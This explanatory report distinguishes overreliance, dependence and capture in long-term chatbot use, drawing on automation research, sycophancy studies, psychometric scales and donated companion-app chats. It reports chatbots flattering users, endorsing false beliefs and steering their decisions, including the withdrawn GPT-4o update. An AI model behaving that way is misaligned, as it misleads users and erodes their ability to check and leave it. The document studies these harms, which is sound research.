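# Dependence and capture in long-term use of AI, and how they differ from overreliance

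## What is overreliance, and why does long use raise other harms?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting or acting on an AI system's output when that output is wrong, or trusting the system beyond what it can do. A doctor who follows a mistaken AI diagnosis overrelies on it, and so does a programmer who pastes in generated code with a security hole. Researchers have studied such errors for decades, first with autopilots and industrial controllers and more recently with chatbots, which run on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies). Unlike autopilots, chatbots also have users who talk to them every day for months about their work, health or marriage. Some of the harms these users can suffer do not depend on the chatbot being wrong.

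### Trust, reliance and error

The vocabulary comes from research on automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described four ways in which people and automation relate. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead an operator to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. (In AI safety, "misuse" now usually means malicious use.) "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. Later writers mostly call this "underreliance", meaning the rejection of correct output. "Abuse" occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how it affects the people left running the system.

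Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. An operator can trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Someone may also have little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A questionnaire about how far people trust a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how often they follow its wrong answers. Researchers have to measure that by observing how people respond to both right and wrong answers.

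Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 77 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers accepted, 18/20, or 90%. Underreliance is the share of right answers rejected, 3/80, or 3.75%. The overall agreement rate of 95% would hide the difference between the two. If each question has a single right answer, the user ends up with 77 to 79 correct, so their checking made the results slightly worse than the AI's alone.

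Real figures can be similar. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The items were hard, chosen because the model had low confidence in them, so the 61% is not an estimate of how often people adopt wrong suggestions on everyday questions.

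The measured rate of overreliance also depends on the definition. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts overreliance only when people had the right answer and then dropped it for the AI's wrong one. Suppose the user in the example could have answered 60 of the questions unaided, including 5 of the 20 that the AI got wrong, and gave up the right answer on 3 of those 5. The rate is then 3 out of 60, or 5%, while the earlier definition gives 90% for the same behaviour. The teams in the study had a rate of 1.7%, which rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

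Overreliance usually gets more attention than underreliance because it often does more harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, but acting on a wrong answer may mean giving the wrong dose.

### When the AI makes no errors

Now suppose the AI improves until it gets all 100 questions right. Overreliance disappears because there are no wrong answers left to accept. But a user who accepts every answer may be unable to do the work if the service goes down for a week. The two rates don't measure this risk, because they cover only what people do when they have the AI's answers.

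In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat this loss as a long-term result of overreliance. People who let an AI do their thinking lose skill and motivation and, as a result, the ability to judge when to trust it. This explanation is plausible, but the error-free case shows that it cannot be the only one. Careful users can become dependent too. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, who mainly described language models as a routine part of their work that they kept using because it made them more productive. The practitioners also described turning to the models before documentation or colleagues, while still verifying the output.

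Overreliance on AI for comfort and company can't be measured by counting accepted errors, because a kind reply isn't right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on decisions has a fairly clear threshold, the acceptance of wrong or harmful output, while emotional support has no equivalent. Setting one by intensity alone would require someone to decide how much support from an AI is too much. The paper instead considers whether the reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy.

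### What changes over weeks and months

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many tasks, from fixing code to planning a holiday. These categories reflect how the products are designed, but some people deliberately steer an assistant into a relationship. Recent US surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

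An early case of attachment to a chatbot is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. It followed scripted patterns, mostly turning users' statements into questions, but users still said they felt understood.

Unlike ELIZA, which had little to go on beyond the user's last message, a present-day chatbot receives the earlier turns of the conversation with each new message, so what the user said an hour ago shapes the next reply. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how real conversation history affects this behaviour. For two weeks, 38 US college students sent their ordinary queries to the study's chatbot, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from those conversations, and measured how readily the models took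 the user's side. Four of the five did so more readily when given some form of this material. A short profile of the user distilled from the conversations raised this over-agreeable behaviour by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout, but the conversations themselves raised the behaviour by 25%. Neither kind of context made a significant difference in GPT 5.1.

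Profiles of that kind resemble chatbot memory systems, which store short notes from a finished conversation and insert them when the user comes back. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user voiced a misconception, then asked five models a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly with no context switched to the answer the misconception favoured. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, the rate was 5.7% when the model had the full conversation and 41.2% when it had only notes from a commercial system called Mem0. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The researchers attribute the increases to notes that include the user's claim but omit the correction that followed it. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate on the moral questions fell to 6.9%, and accurate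 notes often moved models toward right answers they had missed. The conversations were artificial and had at most four turns a side, so they show how memory can go wrong but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

A chatbot is also always available. A friend sleeps, gets bored, has their own troubles and sometimes wants to change the subject, all of which interrupts a habit. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that lists the lack of a natural endpoint among the harmful design patterns of AI companions. The chatbot's manner also changes little from day to day, which gives the user a particular persona to return to. A companion app keeps the same character, name and backstory. An assistant has a default personality, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says deeply affects how people experience and trust it.

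None of this makes long use harmful in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, explicitly excludes very long exchanges, heavy technical use and fondness for the AI from its definition of dependency, unless there is other evidence of it. But long use lets small effects add up. One supportive reply may be appropriate, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, while hundreds of replies that each encourage withdrawal from other people may not be. A safety test that scores one reply at a time will not detect this difference.

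### Training on approval

Chatbots' replies lean toward what users like because of how companies train them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company starts with a model pre-trained on text, trains it further on good responses written by people, and then runs reinforcement learning. In that last step, the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The company tries to reward, among other things, responses that are correct and responses that users like.

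Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It need not involve a false statement of fact. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it disagrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. In its experiments, people rated sycophantic responses as better, placed more trust in the models that gave them, and were more willing to use those models again. A company that trains models on user preferences will therefore find it hard to avoid rewarding sycophancy.

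Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns people's choices between pairs of responses into a numerical reward, r. In an idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model, before this training, endorses it 30% of the time. If endorsing earns a reward of 1 and correcting earns 0, the share of endorsements rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If the rewards are swapped, it falls to 14% at β = 1. The direction of the change therefore depends on whether the learned reward favours agreement, which depends on the people rating the responses. The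 size of the effect also depends on the starting probability. A model that endorsed the belief only 1% of the time before training would still endorse it less than 3% of the time at β = 1.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within three days. Tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. OpenAI concluded that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

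In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to one reply, seconds after reading it, so it can't capture a problem the user notices six months later, such as no longer being able to make a decision alone.

Two other harms, dependence and capture, can build up over long use. Dependence is a state in which a person functions worse, or is distressed, without the AI, whether or not its output is correct. Capture has no settled definition in the literature. Here it means a state in which an AI system directs a person's beliefs, decisions or loyalties, and the person's usual means of correction or exit have weakened.

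## How do dependence and capture differ from overreliance?

The test for overreliance is whether a person accepts wrong output from the AI. The test for dependence is how well they manage without it. The test for capture is whether they can still check the AI against other sources, disagree with it and stop using it.

Overreliance, dependence and capture each require different evidence. Identifying overreliance requires knowing the right answer. Identifying dependence requires knowing what happens to the user during an outage, even if the AI's answers had been good. Capture shows in how the user responds when something opposes the AI's influence, such as a doctor's disagreement with it or a friend's suggestion to spend a month without it.

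### Telling the three apart

Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six cases that a language model had invented. Overreliance alone could lead to this mistake. A lawyer could make it on their first day with a chatbot, never miss the chatbot afterwards, and readily believe the judge who pointed out the error.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind report, gives an example of dependence without overreliance or capture. A visually impaired person decides not to register for a healthcare programme that would help them get around the city, because their AI assistant already does this. Suppose its directions are always right. The user chooses where to go, can ask a passer-by for the name of the street, and would believe the passer-by over the assistant. But if the company drops the feature,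 the user will be left without help getting around the city.

Capture without dependence is harder to picture. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every moral question she faces, such as whether to lend her brother money or report a colleague who pads his expenses. She used to argue about such things with her sister. Now she does what the chatbot recommends, and when her sister objects, she asks the chatbot which of them is right. Its advice may be sensible. She isn't dependent on it, because if the service shut down, she would ring her sister instead and not mind. She could stop using it at any time, but while it runs, she asks it to judge every objection, including any suggestion that she should stop.

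All three harms can also occur together. Imagine a man who has talked to a companion app every night for a year. It tells him, wrongly, that he can safely stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, and he stops. On nights when the app is down, he can't sleep. His wife and his doctor warn him that the advice is dangerous, but he reads their messages to the app and accepts its explanation that they don't understand him.

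Dependence and capture are easy to confuse because difficulty in leaving can be a sign of either. Capture also requires that the AI direct the person. The visually impaired user would find it hard to leave the assistant, but it doesn't determine what they believe or where they go, so they are not captured.

Almost anyone with a chatbot also has a search engine and a telephone, so the ability to check should be judged by whether the person uses such sources and would change their mind because of them. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) compares this to peer review at a journal. Two reviewers can both exercise formal oversight, even if one reconstructs the argument and looks for gaps while the other only checks that the paper sounds plausible. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) likewise holds that a formal right to reject the machine's proposals is not enough, and that people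 must also understand the limits of what they have delegated and be able to step in at those limits.

Chatbots can make users less likely to properly check what they read. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) observes that a search engine returns a list of competing pages, while a chatbot merges them into one fluent answer. Users may then lose the ability to verify the answer, because they can't see where it came from, yet still feel that they understand the subject. Chatbots that link to their sources avoid part of this problem if people open the links.

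Capture can also be limited to one area of life. The woman who defers to a chatbot about right and wrong might still argue with it about her tax return. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research by Yang and Ma that identified five ways in which users relate to AI as a source of knowledge, ranging from treating it as an instrument to letting it displace other authorities. The relationship varied with the task, the subject and the user's expertise.

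### How published definitions divide the same ground

Researchers don't all distinguish these terms in the same way. De Souza Santos and colleagues used earlier work on technology in general to compare dependence and overreliance with addiction, but their comparison doesn't include capture.

| | Dependence | Overreliance | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Regular, functional use that may reduce independent thinking over time | Trust beyond what the system can do | Compulsive use despite bad consequences |
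| Control over use | Mostly intact, but may decline with habit | Partly reduced by misplaced confidence | Impaired |
| Awareness | Usually present, though people may underestimate their use | People think their trust is justified | People often miss or play down the consequences |
| Motive | Usefulness, convenience, routine | Belief in the system's accuracy, less effort in deciding | Craving, compulsion or managing emotions |
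| What reverses it | A deliberate change of habit | A fresh look at the system's limits | Possibly behavioural or clinical support |
| Clinical status | Not a disorder | No clinical definition | Recognised in frameworks for behavioural addiction |

In this table, dependence covers more than functioning worse without the AI. A programmer who uses a model every day but could work just as well without it would count as dependent. Distress when the technology goes away appears only under addiction, a label that researchers disagree about applying to chatbots. Someone who uses a companion app for twenty minutes a day and would grieve if it closed doesn't fit well in any column.

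The row on reversal gives a practical reason to keep the categories separate. Showing people examples of an AI's mistakes may correct their excessive trust, but it will do little for someone who already catches those mistakes and still can't finish a day's work without the AI.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest catalogue of AI risks, groups dependence with overreliance. The MIT-led project collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted most of them into 24 categories. One category, "overreliance and unsafe use", includes emotional and material dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI, and harm from using AI in a medical emergency. Another, "loss of human agency and autonomy", includes handing key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Emotional dependence and the loss of thinking skills therefore fall into different categories.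 Capture could go in either of them, or under misinformation, which includes "filter bubbles" in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs.

The researchers can use this grouping without believing that dependence is a kind of overreliance. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the repository's coders put each risk in its single most relevant category, without treating the categories as mutually exclusive. But the grouping matters when people use it to set priorities. In that study, 272 experts rated the 24 categories for severity and likelihood of harm, so their rating for "overreliance and unsafe use" had to cover both a doctor misled by a wrong answer and a user who can't part with an AI companion.

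Manzini and colleagues define dependence by the difficulty of leaving an assistant. Dependence is emotional when the user finds it emotionally hard, or even impossible, to part with the assistant, and material when leaving would make the user worse off in practical ways. Neither definition requires the assistant's output to be wrong. Material dependence gives developers a moral duty to meet the user's needs, or at least to reduce the harm if they withdraw the service. Emotional dependence threatens the user's autonomy, because someone could exploit the attachment to make them believe or choose something they otherwise wouldn't.

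That second danger is close to capture, but it starts from attachment, and the woman with the moral questions isn't attached to her chatbot. Another of their observations applies to her more directly. People correct one another partly through anger, disappointment and loss of respect. An AI assistant has no feelings or will of its own for these to affect, so this ordinary means of correction is missing.

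### Would the person endorse it?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, says that the acceptable kinds of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it, but the situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

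This test works well for dependence because it doesn't require the AI to have made a mistake and it allows for harmless dependence. It is less useful for capture, since the AI may already be shaping the person's reflection. If the woman in the example were asked whether she endorses her reliance on the chatbot, she might consult it first and would probably say yes.

A later passage of the constitution better describes what is wrong in her case. It compares AI with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people trust without being able to verify what they learn. Such trust is healthy if the source is reliable and the trust is sensitive to that reliability. Suppose an update made the chatbot's moral advice worse. A user who still argued with her sister might notice her sister and the chatbot disagreeing more and begin to question the chatbot, but the captured user would take the chatbot's side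 as before.

The same condition keeps ordinary deference from counting as capture. As Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts for much of what they know. A patient who can't check a diagnosis can still learn that the doctor has lost their licence, or ask for a second opinion.

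### Where the word "capture" comes from

The term "capture" was used in politics before it was applied to chatbots. In "regulatory capture", an industry comes to steer the agency that should be supervising it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) applies the term to what people care about. By his definition, value capture happens to an agent, either a person or a group, whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. The agent encounters an explicit version of some value in its surroundings, typically one that is simplified, standardised or expressed as a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant part of life.

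C. Thi Nguyen's opening example of capture is a couple who went on a long European holiday with friends and turned down the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their fitness trackers. They had bought the trackers willingly, and Nguyen counts such voluntary cases as capture. He excludes people who keep the number under reflective control, such as someone who aims for a daily step count as a rough stand-in for health, asks after a few months whether they feel better, and drops the target if they don't.

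C. Thi Nguyen also describes "application capture", in which people keep stating the same values but let something external determine what those values require. An academic may still claim to care about truth and understanding while judging every article by its citations. Similarly, the woman with the chatbot would sincerely say that she values honesty and loyalty, but she lets the chatbot determine what they require on a given day. The comparison isn't exact. Nguyen's main complaint about metrics is that institutions make them uniform, so they don't fit anyone's circumstances. A chatbot can tailor its verdict to the user, which removes some of that objection and may also make the verdict easier to accept.

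In informal writing on AI safety, "epistemic capture" describes people whose long conversations with a chatbot have damaged their ability to correct their own beliefs. The term is appealing partly as an alternative to "AI psychosis", since many of these people keep their jobs and have no hallucinations. But it is vague, because a cult or a series of conspiracy videos can have a similar effect.

Other writers use different terms for related ideas. *Position: AI as Part of Self* refers to a transfer of "epistemic agency" from user to system. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces "epistemia", in which users feel they have an answer without having judged it. Anthropic researchers who study chatbot conversations write about "disempowerment".

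The closest thing to a formal definition is for another term, "lock-in", which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In the paper's model, one AI advises a group of people who are all estimating the same unknown quantity and who keep gathering noisy evidence about it. The AI learns from the beliefs they express and gives everyone the combined result. People treat this result as independent information, although it already includes their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

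Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means the other's belief counts as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the probability that the estimates settle on the true value is zero, however much evidence people gather. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet this condition. With a single user, the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one side must give the other's belief more weight than its own.

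The result concerns people who become permanently fixed on a false belief, whereas capture can involve true beliefs and may be reversible. The model also leaves out fact-checking and other independent information, which Qiu and colleagues list among the forces that pull people away from lock-in. The capture test checks for those forces.

"Capture" has no settled meaning, so any definition involves a choice. This report's working definition follows C. Thi Nguyen's: capture requires that something external dominates a person's reasoning, though the person may have welcomed it. The report extends his idea from values to beliefs, decisions and loyalties. It also considers outside means of correction, such as other people, other sources and the option of leaving, in addition to the person's own reflective control, which is Nguyen's focus. "Epistemic capture" here means capture of belief, in which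 the AI replaces the sources a person would otherwise use to check what is true.

### Are these only degrees of overreliance?

A sceptic might accept all these cases and still see dependence and capture as more extreme forms of overreliance. Some published definitions support this view. Ibrahim and colleagues count both accepting wrong output and delegating inappropriately as overreliance, and they extend the term to reliance on AI for emotional support and companionship. If overreliance means relying on AI more than one should, then harmful dependence and capture are overreliance by definition.

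Dependence and capture are different harms from overreliance, not higher degrees of it. If they were higher degrees, anyone who had reached them would also accept a lot of wrong output, but the visually impaired user accepts none. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from "overdependence", a pattern of substituting AI for one's own judgement and learning, and note that each can arise without the other.

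Perfect accuracy would end overreliance in the narrow sense, but dependence and capture would remain. The visually impaired user would still be left without help when the service closed, and the woman would still hear her sister's objections only through the chatbot.

That last part may not be a harm if the chatbot is always right. Some philosophers argue that when an authority is more reliable than you, its verdict should replace your own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for applying this to AI. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy, a user alone answers them with 70% accuracy, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of the questions. If the user overrules the AI in a random half of those disagreements, the accuracy of the final answers falls from 95% to 82.5%, so full deference looks like the rational policy.

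Lange still rejects it. The AI may have missed something the user knows. Its record of success can make it seem infallible, and it shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or visible errors of reasoning, that help people recognise when a human expert is wrong. A doctor who stops thinking about a diagnosis and adopts the AI's verdict also has no reasons of their own for it. Lange proposes that users defer by default, except when the question lies outside the AI's tested area, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has relevant information that the AI probably missed.

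If users knew that a system was perfect, those four situations would hardly matter, and the only remaining reason not to defer to it on factual questions would be the loss of their own understanding. The reply to the sceptic is therefore stronger for dependence than for capture of factual belief. But no user can know that a system is perfect and will remain so after the next update. Finding out would take an independent check, and capture weakens those checks. It is also unclear what perfect accuracy would mean for the questions the woman asks, since people disagree about right and wrong and have no agreed answers to score the chatbot against.

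Another objection is that losing a skill may not matter if the tool is good enough, as with calculators. Ibrahim and colleagues agree that slower mental arithmetic is a minor loss, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They are more concerned about language models for two reasons. First, the models aren't yet reliable in all the areas where people use them, though this concern weakens as models improve. Second, the skills at risk include critical reasoning and judgement, which people use to evaluate everything else, including the AI. This concern would remain however accurate the models became.

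The sceptic is right that the harms overlap in practice. Dependence can reduce checking and so increase overreliance. Suppose a programmer catches 15 of the 20 errors in an AI's code, but only 8 out of 20 after a year of writing almost no code by hand. The rate of overreliance has risen from 25% to 60%, although the AI is no worse. Capture can also raise the rate, because people who no longer consult anyone else have fewer chances to discover that an answer was wrong.

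## How do researchers measure dependence and capture?

Researchers study dependence and capture by asking users about their habits, observing what happens when a service disappears, reading conversations that users have donated, and testing chatbots on invented users. They use these methods because counting the errors users accept doesn't measure either one. The methods mostly detect signs of dependence. Capture is harder to observe and has no established measure.

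### Questionnaires

Yu and colleagues developed the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024 with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Users rate 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and a higher total means their use is harder to control and more disruptive. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reports that people's scores were stable when they took the test twice, and that higher scorers spent more time on ChatGPT and were more depressed.

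*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 US adults using nine of the statements, reworded to cover any chatbot, and a new one about becoming "fully absorbed". One of the nine is "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI conversational agents". Others concern hiding one's use from family, losing interest in other activities, and opening a chatbot without meaning to. The researchers dropped the statements about feeling anxious or irritable without access and about failing to cut down, because a separate dependence questionnaire in the same survey covered them. Those two are the closest to dependence, so someone could score low on this version and still be distressed by an outage.

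Most people score near the bottom of these scales. In Yu's sample, the average total was 15.9 and the median was 13, two points above the minimum. A total of 21 reached the 80th percentile, even though it averages 1.9 per statement, which is below the second-lowest of the four answers. Only seven of the 114 adults in the US survey averaged above the neutral midpoint. Neither of the main psychiatric manuals recognises a chatbot disorder, so researchers have no diagnosis to check a cut-off score against. Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely. Vasiliu cites studies that found dependence in 17% of Chinese adolescents, rising to 24% a semester later, and addictive patterns in 33% of a group of Zimbabwean undergraduates. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different questionnaires and samples.

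Many of the questionnaires come from research on other habits. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and traced the origins of the scales used in them.

| Questionnaire | What its developers adapted |
|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder |
| AI Dependence Scale | Smartphone addiction scales |
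| Generative AI Addiction scale | A social media addiction scale |
| AI Addiction scale | Two computer addiction scales |
| Dependence on AI scale | Psychiatric criteria for compulsive behaviour and dependence |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | Earlier scales for dependence on AI and other technology, plus interviews |

One study even borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

Researchers sometimes adapt a scale by changing just a noun. *From low sense of control to problematic smartphone use severity* (2021) used a social media addiction scale reworded for smartphones, including the item "Felt an urge to use the Smartphone more and more?" A six-item scale for generative AI (GAI) has almost the same item, "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more", quoted in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative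 artificial intelligence use* quotes another, "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success". Respondents rate each item from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), and the score is the average.

Such wording can produce false positives when the technology is also a tool for work. A programmer whose job involves more AI every month might report a growing urge to use it without having any problem. Dagnino and colleagues object that most of the scales assume that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming, when researchers should test whether it does.

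One study's scale, described by Dagnino and colleagues, combines several kinds of items in a single score. Some are about emotional dependence, such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT", while others are about losing control or preferring ChatGPT for finding information. A high scorer could therefore be a lonely person or a student who likes the search results. The LLM-D12 scale avoids this problem by separating dependence on a language model for tasks from emotional dependence on it. The LLM Dependence Scale also has two parts, but their names are confusing. Its "functional dependence" items mostly reflect trust in the model's output, while its "existential dependence" items cover withdrawal, tolerance (needing more and more use) and disruption of daily life.

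Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistical check on a questionnaire, doesn't detect this kind of mixing. It rises towards 1 as people's answers to different items go up and down together. For k items with an average correlation of r, standardised alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Suppose a questionnaire has five items on loneliness and five on work habits, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0.3 between the groups. The average correlation is 0.48 and alpha is 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent, although the questionnaire measures two different things. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* reports an alpha of 0.91 for eight items on topics including loss of control, overreliance, academic avoidance and emotional dependence.

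Factor analysis is a stricter check because it tests whether one underlying trait can account for the pattern of answers. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave a translated version to 301 adults and also obtained an alpha of 0.91. But the single-trait model fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.819 (researchers usually want at least 0.90), and its RMSEA, a measure of error, was 0.178 (they usually want 0.08 or less). Tiring and İslamoğlu also used the same 301 people to find the structure and to confirm it. Their conclusion that the Turkish version is valid is therefore stronger than their evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, used a better design, randomly splitting 19,484 Chinese school students into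 two groups, one for each step.

Even a well-built questionnaire depends on what people notice and admit about themselves. This is a particular problem for capture because someone who lets a chatbot settle every argument may sincerely report having an open mind. Most of the studies Dagnino and colleagues reviewed surveyed people only once. If depressed people score higher, such a survey can't show whether the depression or the heavy use came first.

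### Taking the AI away

Someone who agrees with "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" is making a prediction, which researchers can check by observing the person when they can't use ChatGPT. Companies have occasionally made this kind of observation possible by accident. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down. Vasiliu describes similar reactions on a Reddit forum after Replika removed erotic role-play.

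These episodes are evidence of real distress, but they don't show how common it is. The people who post about losing a companion are probably those who miss it most, and researchers seldom know how many others left without posting about it. Grief also doesn't prove that the relationship was harmful, since people grieve for good friends too.

Functional dependence is hard to measure because researchers need to know how well a person worked before using AI. Suppose a programmer completed six tasks a week before using AI, completes ten with it, and completes only four when it is unavailable. The fall from ten to six is the loss of a useful tool. The further fall to four suggests that the programmer has lost skill, but researchers can detect it only if someone recorded the original rate.

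Removing access is a poor test for capture. A woman who lets a chatbot judge her sister's objections would look healthy during an outage, because she would turn to her sister again. To see the problem, researchers would have to observe her while she had access to the chatbot.

### Reading donated conversations

Conversations contain behaviour that users may not notice or report. Nguyen and colleagues studied chats donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. After they removed transcripts that consisted only of fictional role-play, 114 transcripts from 110 people remained. They drew up a list of 14 behaviours from earlier research and a separate list of 35 harms. They call the behaviours "emotional overreliance", but most are signs of attachment or emotional dependence, and users can show them without accepting any wrong answers.

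Three to five annotators labelled each transcript independently and kept the labels that a majority supported. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table lists how often they found each behaviour and the best score an AI classifier achieved in detecting it.

| Behaviour | Instances | Transcripts (of 114) | Best F1 score |
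|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Seeking comfort from it (emotional dependence) | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge emotional matters (emotional deference) | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Distress when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Catching emotions from it | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
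| Distress about the attachment | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Claiming that only the AI meets one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less alone | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Having no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

At least one behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63%). This figure doesn't measure the rate of dependence, because the two most common behaviours, confiding in the AI and treating it as a companion, can be harmless. The emotional dependence label applied to 16 transcripts (14%). The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of all user messages and were concentrated in a few relationships, with five transcripts containing 61% of those messages.

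Compulsive return is hard to see in a record of one or two sittings, and most of the transcripts cover too short a period to show a habit forming over months. Half of the donors whose files had usable timestamps had a chat history spanning about two and a half hours or less. The average was 92 days because a few histories were very long.

The annotators could link harm to the AI in 12 transcripts, each from a different person. One woman treated a character called Alaric as her romantic partner and credited him with helping to keep her alive. She felt guilty about not spending enough time with him and was hurt when he stopped sending her poems and gifts. A man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked his name. A woman with family troubles expressed self-hatred after her chatbot suggested seeing a therapist, which she couldn't afford. Another woman asked for advice about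 her boyfriend and told the chatbot that she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly.

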